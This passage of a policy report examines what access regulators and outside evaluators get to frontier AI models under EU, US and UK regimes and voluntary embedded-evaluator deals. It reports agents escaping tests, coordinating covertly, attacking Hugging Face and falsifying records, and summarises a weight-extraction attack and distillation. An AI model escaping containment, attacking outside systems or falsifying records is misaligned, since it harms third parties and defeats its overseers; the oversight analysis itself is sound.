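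The timing is a bigger weakness. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation did not postpone Article 74, but it did postpone the duty to draw up technical documentation and the requirements that an authority would use source code to check. Until those duties apply, an authority may have a right to see documentation that no one has yet been required to produce.

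The Omnibus also gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority, including on-site inspections, for the systems it supervises itself. If a national authority asks the Office to act on one of these systems, the Office has four months to say whether it will.

#### Bodies that protect fundamental rights

An equality body investigating the same hiring tool has a weaker right to information. Under the original Article 77, bodies that enforce fundamental rights could request any documentation the Act required for a high-risk use, and only had to inform the market surveillance authority of the request. Since the Omnibus amended Article 77, they have had to request access through that authority instead. The authority must give them access to what they need for their mandates and, where necessary, obtain it from the company "without undue delay".

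The new wording helps equality bodies by covering information as well as documentation, and a small body no longer has to pursue a large company alone. If the documents do not settle the matter, an equality body can still ask the authority to organise a technical test and take part in it. The European Parliament and Council also state that equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly. But a body without such a power now depends on the authority's diligence, and Article 77 sets no deadline for the authority and no penalty for delay.

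#### Confidentiality

Article 78 requires overseers to protect trade secrets and source code, and to request only what is strictly necessary for their task. The experts whom the Commission appoints have similar duties. When police, immigration or asylum authorities develop their own high-risk systems, the technical documentation must stay on their premises. The supervising authority can demand immediate access or a copy, but only staff with the right security clearance may see the documentation.

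In proceedings that could end in a fine, the Commission can disclose information over a company's objection if it finds an overriding interest in doing so. It has to give a week's notice and, if the company objects, a reasoned decision. A company that is asked to justify its secrecy claims document by document and fails to do so risks losing the protection.

#### Tests before release

Whether any of this applies while a model is still in the laboratory is disputed. Article 2(8), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, excludes research, testing and development on AI models before a company places them on the market. Article 2(6) also excludes models that developers make and use solely for scientific research.

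The dispute became practical when AI agents escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and broke into other organisations' systems. By October 2026 the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argued that the law does not cover such testing because of the exemption, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations, possibly that month.

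The Act's text supports both sides. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this may not help the Commission, because the Act defines such testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that breaks out of a simulated environment is not obviously doing that. Article 55 favours the Commission, because it obliges developers of the most capable models to deal with systemic risks that may stem from "development" as well as from sale and use. The Commission's rules also include the possibility of keeping a model off the market, which implies some power to act before release. But implementing rules cannot widen the Act they implement, so a court may have to decide. If the lawyers are right, the strongest access right in AI oversight begins only when a model goes on sale.

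#### "Appropriate" access under the Code of Practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly fills this gap, because its signatories agree to have outside evaluators test their riskiest models. They may skip outside testing if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if they searched and found no qualified evaluator. The evaluators should get "appropriate" access, a term the code leaves undefined and that Charnock and colleagues try to define with their three levels of access.

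The Commission's rules for its own evaluations also require access to be "appropriate", but there the Commission chooses what to access and sets a deadline, with a possible fine. Under the code, the developer is the first to judge what access is appropriate for its own inspection. The European Parliament and Council say such codes have limited legal effect, and following one does not create a presumption that a company complies with the Act. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through binding rules. A company can still point to a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate to show that it meets its duties.

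### The United States

#### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The summary must state how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must explain the redactions in general terms.

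Some information goes only to the state. Developers must report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must report to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also bars retaliation against employees who report dangers, which gives the state a source of information besides the company's own reports.

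New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and follows a similar design. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither law gives outside evaluators a right to test a model. A company that never invites an evaluator can comply with SB 53 by stating that it hasn't. The laws make it riskier for companies to publish false statements. They also give overseers written commitments to compare with a company's conduct, but no direct way to make that comparison.

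#### Subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has stronger powers over records. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

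This is a full right of access. A company can contest a demand, but the FTC can ask a court to enforce it. The agency can also question people under oath, for example about who knew of a failed test before a release. The power's weakness is that the FTC usually uses it after the event. The agency needs a suspicion to investigate, and it investigates whether the company misled or unfairly harmed consumers. If a company described a dangerous model honestly, the FTC might have little to pursue. The agency also normally keeps what it collects confidential unless it brings a case.

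#### Bills in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would provide access earlier, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

The proposals differ in when the government would examine AI models and whether it would do so from inside the company. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The developer would have a reason to co-operate, because it would lose sales if approval were delayed. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could then see how a company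 uses its unreleased models, which an approval check at the end of development would probably miss. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

### The White House accord

For now, federal policy relies on promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. They promised internal controls, independent outside assessments and a board committee to review progress. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described it as a start. Trump also told reporters that it was "very hard" to have somebody "get into these models".

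The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same day, they are to form an internal safety team and announce how they will introduce technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

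The accord's published terms also do not specify what access auditors get, whether they may publish their findings, or what happens if a company refuses a request. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract that gives its auditor only a customer account and a set of slides, or one that provides the weights, the internal test records and a desk in the office. Because the company chooses and pays the auditor, an auditor that asks for too much may lose the work to a less demanding competitor.

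Auditors have noticed this gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, finds a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market would protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who do not. Both auditors would gain from rules that favour established firms, but the gap exists regardless of their incentive. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a path to self-regulation while accepting that it leaves questions unanswered. Self-regulation can adapt faster than a statute, but the public learns very little from a promise of an "external audit" unless it also knows what the auditor could see.

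### The framework that the White House did not publish

The administration also wrote a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models, but told a handful of companies at a private meeting that it would not release the framework. Officials also said they would hold a public event to promote it. Semafor reported that companies outside the meeting might not volunteer for a review because they knew too little about it. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for the framework's release in September 2026. Their letter warned that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust.

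The White House did not answer Semafor's question about its reasons for secrecy, but there are several possible reasons. A detailed account of the tests would help developers train their models to pass them. It could also show attackers which dangers the government worries about and which it does not check. Officials may also want to change the procedure quickly as models improve, without defending each change in public.

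These reasons justify keeping the test questions secret, and perhaps some of the methods, but not procedural details such as which models qualify, how long a review lasts, what access reviewers ask for and what follows from a bad result. Publishing these details would barely help an attacker, and withholding them makes it hard to tell whether two companies get the same treatment. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. That description may be too strong for a review that companies can decline, but the public cannot check whether declining has consequences.

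### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute has no statutory power to examine a model. Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, but it did not get access in September 2026 despite its money and expertise.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. Kelly (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had not given the institute the model to test before the launch, although it had given access to similar American organisations. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of a model's pre-release testing.

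*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported on 25 September that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before British testers saw them, "because they're American companies". This may explain why Anthropic had declined to submit a model. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had done so, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

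The White House's request could explain both decisions. But the request was not reported until more than three weeks after Mythos 5.1 was launched, and it is unclear when the White House first made it, so Anthropic may have held back the first model for its own reasons. A general aversion to outside scrutiny is a less likely reason, because on 9 September the company promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI (Semafor, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026).

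The American government then reversed its decision. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that developers could again share models with the British before release (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). Access resumed, and in December the institute published results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2.

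A British statute would have solved only part of the problem. In June the United States had temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from both. A company facing a British duty to provide access and an American ban on it would have to break one of them, and most of its staff and assets are in America. The European Commission could face the same conflict. In September, however, the White House made a request rather than an order. A British legal duty would have given the companies a reason to refuse that request and the institute a way to insist on access.

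### How the regimes compare

The table rates what each regime guarantees on paper for the six parts of an access right. Overseers sometimes get more in practice, as the British institute usually does. The table omits the bills in Congress because they are not law.

| Regime | Who may look | At what | When | With what means | What they may say | Who decides on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
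| EU, general-purpose models (Articles 91 and 92) | Strong: AI Office and appointed experts | Strong: documents, code, weights, infrastructure; no mention of interviews | Partial: on request, but disputed before release | Strong: up to employee-level access, with logging off | Partial: trade secrets protected | Strong: Commission can fine, courts can review |
| EU, high-risk systems (Article 74) | Strong: national authorities | Strong for data and documents; code as a last resort | Weak until the main duties apply in 2027 and 2028 | Strong: remote access, inspections, samples | Partial: trade secrets protected | Partial: penalties vary by country |
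| EU, fundamental-rights bodies (Article 77) | Strong: public bodies on a national list | Partial: information and documents; tests on request | Partial: "without undue delay" | Weak: they rely on another authority | Partial: trade secrets protected | Weak: no stated remedy |
| California and New York | Partial: the public and a state office | Weak: documents the company writes | Partial: at release and after incidents | Weak: no right to test | Partial: incident reports largely confidential | Partial: the state can seek penalties |
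| FTC subpoenas | Strong: the agency | Partial: records and testimony | Weak: usually after the event | Strong: compulsory demands | Partial: confidential unless it brings a case | Strong: a court |
| White House accord | Weak: an auditor the company picks | Not stated | Weak: a date for hiring only | Not stated | Not stated | None: no enforcement |
| White House review framework | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Weak: companies can decline |
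| UK AI Security Institute | Weak: only if the company agrees | Weak: whatever the company agrees to | Weak: often before release, but not assured | Partial: strong staff and funding, no legal powers | Partial: it publishes some results | None: the company |

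## What have outside evaluators been allowed to see and publish?

Most outside evaluators work on terms that a developer offers, and the public rarely sees those terms. But in the second half of 2026, several evaluators described theirs in detail, some because they had secured the right to do so before starting work.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to communicate with one another, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days.

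OpenAI let outsiders investigate while its own inquiry was still under way. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, who worked under a contract with METR. They published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The agreement, reached on 29 July, limited the evaluators to seven questions. They could ask which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. The first six resemble questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

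Within those limits, OpenAI gave the researchers about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the raw chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. The researchers also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. When safety filters interfered with the analysis, OpenAI gave them a version of its model without the filters.

But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. They also could not question the main model, an internal research model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. They did not see OpenAI's report on the incident before publication, although OpenAI drew on their findings to write it.

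#### How two more visits changed the data

The researchers were originally due to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time. METR believes the broader data from these visits greatly strengthened the report.

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers used the second visit partly to find out how OpenAI had put the data together, and they noted in their second draft that the set was incomplete. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had, which OpenAI had found with a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board.

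Transcripts chosen for signs of an attack can show how it unfolded, but they are unreliable for estimating how many agents stayed out of it, because they tend to leave those agents out. The final report estimates that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. On the third visit, the researchers also learned that a recurring word they had taken for a stage in the agents' project was an agent's name.

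They then checked whether the larger set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. This technique is useful for any overseer who cannot search the records directly, because the messages and the transcripts came from separate records, and a company that wanted to conceal an agent would have to remove it from both.

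Other parts of the investigation relied more on trust. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the researchers noticed nothing to contradict this. There were more than a thousand transcripts, and many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the researchers gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. The researchers found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. An open model running on OpenAI's own computers might have provided a second opinion without the transcripts leaving the company.

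#### What the researchers could not investigate

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The researchers' own evidence supported the end date, but confirming the start date was out of scope.

The dates excluded much relevant activity. OpenAI said in a conference talk that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July. The agreement also ruled out examining how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's investigation and planned fixes. The researchers did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

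The report can therefore explain what the agents did and what reasons they gave, but not whether OpenAI should have prevented their actions or has since done enough. A regulator or a customer might care more about those last two questions. The agreement had already kept the answers out of the report, so nobody had to redact them.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It allowed at most 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning in the public version, compared with more than 100 in the private one, so the researchers paraphrased others. It also removed some figures and some background on how the main model was trained and used. METR had secured in advance the right to describe the scope and terms of the work. The report begins with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to the conclusions. This is much more informative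 than an unexplained gap, although readers have to take METR's word for what was important.

#### Was it independent?

The researchers call the exercise an "excellent precedent" for outside investigations of such incidents. They have a good case on access, because few outsiders have seen so much raw material so soon after a failure, and OpenAI responded to complaints about the data by supplying more. The findings were also unflattering. Hundreds of agents had joined an attack that they recognised was outside their task, and about 7% of the transcripts contained records that an agent had falsified.

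The argument against calling the work independent is that OpenAI controlled the conditions. The company chose the dates, retrieved the data, approved the questions and decided which non-public details the researchers could publish. It also commented on the draft, and the researchers changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

In a footnote, the researchers write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions on the seven questions, but readers cannot tell from the footnote which passages would otherwise have been blunter.

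A less candid group would have left the footnote out, so it would be unfair to treat it as an admission of bias. Evaluators who work by permission are under pressure because they may want to be invited back, a concern that an overseer with a right of access does not have. The group had more independence in reaching its findings than in setting the terms of the investigation, which is a better precedent for sharing data than for deciding what outsiders may ask.

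### Testing before release

Most outside evaluation has been more limited. A developer gives an evaluator an unreleased model shortly before launch, and the evaluator runs its own tests. Charnock and colleagues found that some evaluators had less than a week, and in September 2026 the British institute had no time with Claude Mythos 5.1.

OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported tests of this kind since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside assessments of whether the model could work alone for long periods, scheme, deceive, undermine oversight, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. This list covers a wide range of risks but does not show how deeply each group could examine the model.

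Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even a thorough test of the final version comes too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while the company is using a model internally, often long before release. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. The final version may also detect that it is being tested. Apollo had something to gain from this argument because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator at the time, but the Hugging Face incident supports it. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI said it did not intend to release as a product, so a pre-release test might never have included it.

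A more recent kind of exercise looks at the company as well as the model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chain of thought, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals instead of before each launch. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information could go into the public report.

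### The offers of September 2026

The Hugging Face attack made embedded evaluation a public issue. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the idea, and on 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, speaking of "employee-like access" to internal systems. Anthropic and OpenAI also appeared to promise evaluators freedom to publish. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

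*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the principles that OpenAI published on 22 September and wanted assessors to follow. Assessors would examine the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is managing the risks of an activity adequately. They would check whether the evidence holds up, whether the team followed the conditions it had set itself, and whether training had rewarded deception. These questions go well beyond those of the August investigation, which could not consider OpenAI's safeguards. But developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

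Delaying publication to give a company time to fix a problem is reasonable when the details would tell attackers how to exploit it. Delay is harder to justify when the finding is that the company ignored its own policy, since publishing that would not make the breach more dangerous.

*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed staff in the company as evaluators. In announcing the agreement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. One contract is unlikely to make a firm of Accenture's size financially dependent on Anthropic, but Accenture still has a reason to avoid upsetting its client, because Anthropic can decide not to renew the contract.

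### The dispute over publication

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that the companies were privately seeking significant control over publication while publicly promising editorial freedom.

The companies said they feared that evaluators working inside one developer could carry trade secrets to a rival. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the embedded teams work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, a training method might be both a commercial advantage and the cause of a model's deceptive behaviour.

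Having a developer's employees watch the evaluators could do more damage than redaction. An engineer may hesitate to describe a problem when a colleague from the legal department is in the room, and the observer also learns what the evaluators are looking for. The European Commission can avoid the second risk by ordering a developer to stop logging the Commission's own evaluations.

Reuters reported that the talks moved quickly. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), which summarizes the Reuters story, reports that negotiations over editorial restrictions continued until October. Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced terms that gave up any veto.

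#### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started to give METR "employee-like access". Six METR staff received company laptops, office space, and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It does not pay METR for the work. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, and that its funds come from individuals, charities and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

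METR will publish its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot block them. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. These include customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, without revealing what they cover.

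These terms are better than those of August, which let OpenAI redact anything non-public. Anthropic has to fit each redaction into a category. The right to call a redaction unjustified also gives the company a reason to redact sparingly.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work, but METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it, whereas a bank cannot send its regulator's examiners away. Critics cite possible conflicts of interest and failures in the auditing industry, and want stronger government regulation.

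#### A verdict without most of its evidence

METR's reports of 5 November show how much evidence a company can withhold without vetoing an evaluator's conclusions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

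For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, as OpenAI had in August. That right is broader than the one Anthropic had announced for the embedded team three weeks earlier, so the assessment may be a poor guide to how the new terms will work in practice. But METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

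The same access let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. It was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

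METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement left out a doubt that its own staff had written down, though the statement was not false. Readers know about the omission because METR had seen both the public statement and what the staff had written, and Anthropic let it describe the difference.

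Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, had argued in September that evaluators should publish their evidence as well as their judgments. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can give a short opinion because accountants broadly agree on how to reach one, but AI evaluators have no such agreement.

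METR's November assessment supports her point, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have read it differently, but they cannot check. Companies need not publish everything, since some details would help attackers or competitors. But a conclusion without its evidence is worth less in this field than in an established one, even when the evaluator is honest and had excellent access.

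### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI named its own embedded assessors on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

The four have different jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to date, including failures the company's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. METR also recently helped OpenAI stress-test its monitoring, and the two have preliminarily agreed on another assessment of that monitoring. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the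 models safer, but it is closer to adding skills OpenAI lacks than to checking OpenAI's claims.

Apollo Research and Transluce have described their terms most fully, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* respectively. The table compares those terms with the two earlier arrangements.

| Arrangement | People and time | What they may see | What they may publish |
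|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, August | Three researchers, six days | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages, and conversations with nine researchers | Answers to seven questions; OpenAI can redact anything non-public |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six staff with desks and laptops | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see | Its own assessments; redactions only in categories fixed in advance |
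| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Six staff, four months | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and approved employees | Two reports; OpenAI can request redaction of confidential details, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Staff approved by OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety cases | One report, with nothing on internal-only models; OpenAI can request redaction of non-public details |

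Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must tell OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. Von Arx wants freer conversations because employees "tell you what you're missing", which matters because evaluators can request a document only if they suspect it exists.

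OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that of an employee. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI chose credible partners and may have met its commitments under the White House accord, but concludes that it has not kept Altman's promise. On the published terms, that conclusion is hard to dispute. OpenAI may still keep the promise, since it and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

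#### Two limits on what the assessors can report

Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. In the invented case of Heron, an engineer remembered that the team had dropped a safety filter to meet a deadline. Under Apollo's terms, the overseer could report this only if the company confirmed it or she found the decision in the records. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company a say over the evidence it is most likely to find embarrassing. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, which makes it harder for OpenAI to keep a refusal secret.

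Transluce faces a stricter limit. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal model, it could tell OpenAI but not the public. Embedded evaluators are supposed to examine what happens before release, but Transluce will be able to publish results only about models that the public can already use.

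Under the agreement, Transluce will give its unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can take disputes over access or redaction to the company's executives and then to the committee. The committee is more independent than the team under assessment, but it is still part of the organisation that Transluce is assessing, and no outside body can overrule OpenAI.

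The new arrangements reflect some of the concerns that Reuters reported. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. But any ban on working for two developers at once can apply only to individuals, because METR as an organisation now has agreements with both companies.

Evaluators have also begun to set their own conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, publishes a standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the terms it worked under. It has also promised to publish what additional access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare what access developers grant and refuse. Such a standard cannot force a company to grant access, but it can make it harder to describe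 narrow access as independent oversight.

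## When do security and trade secrets justify withholding access?

Developers who limit an evaluator's access usually cite security or trade secrets. They may mean that access could leak the model itself, help attackers, or show rivals how the company works. Companies often don't distinguish between these claims, although they may have good evidence for one and very little for another. The claims also call for different precautions. For instance, keeping the weights on the company's own servers protects the model but does not stop an evaluator from telling a competitor about the company's training methods.

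### Could access leak the model?

In the clearest case, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues blame the leak on human error, technical error and inadequate protection. Because Meta had let copies leave its control, the leak is strong evidence against handing out weights, but much weaker evidence against letting evaluators use a model that stays on the developer's servers.

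An evaluator can still learn something about the weights without a copy. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this using the scores a model gives to possible next words. A language model's last step turns an internal list of *h* numbers into a score for every word it knows, often tens of thousands of them. Each list of scores therefore contains only *h* numbers' worth of information. Once an attacker has collected enough lists, each new one is a combination of earlier ones, and the number of lists needed to reach this point is *h*, the model's width. The same calculation recovers the final layer of weights, apart from some ambiguity in how the numbers are arranged.

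Carlini and colleagues extracted this layer from two older OpenAI models for under $20 and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. The layer is a small part of a model, and the rest is much harder to extract. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) describes how to assemble partly recovered weights into a complete network, but several stages still need gradients, internal activations or some of the true weights. Ordinary customers have none of these, but an evaluator with white-box access might, so developers are right that deeper access increases the risk of extraction.

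A rival can also copy much of what a model does by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. If a company already sells access to a model, giving access to one evaluator whose identity it knows adds little to this risk. The evaluator adds more risk when the model is unreleased, because hardly anyone else outside the company can query it.

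### Could access help attackers?

An attacker could benefit from an evaluator's findings or from her access. Charnock and colleagues note that tests of safety filters reveal the filters' weaknesses, and that transcripts of biological tests may contain details about specific pathogens. If the evaluator has access to a version of the model without refusal training, anyone who got hold of her login could use it too.

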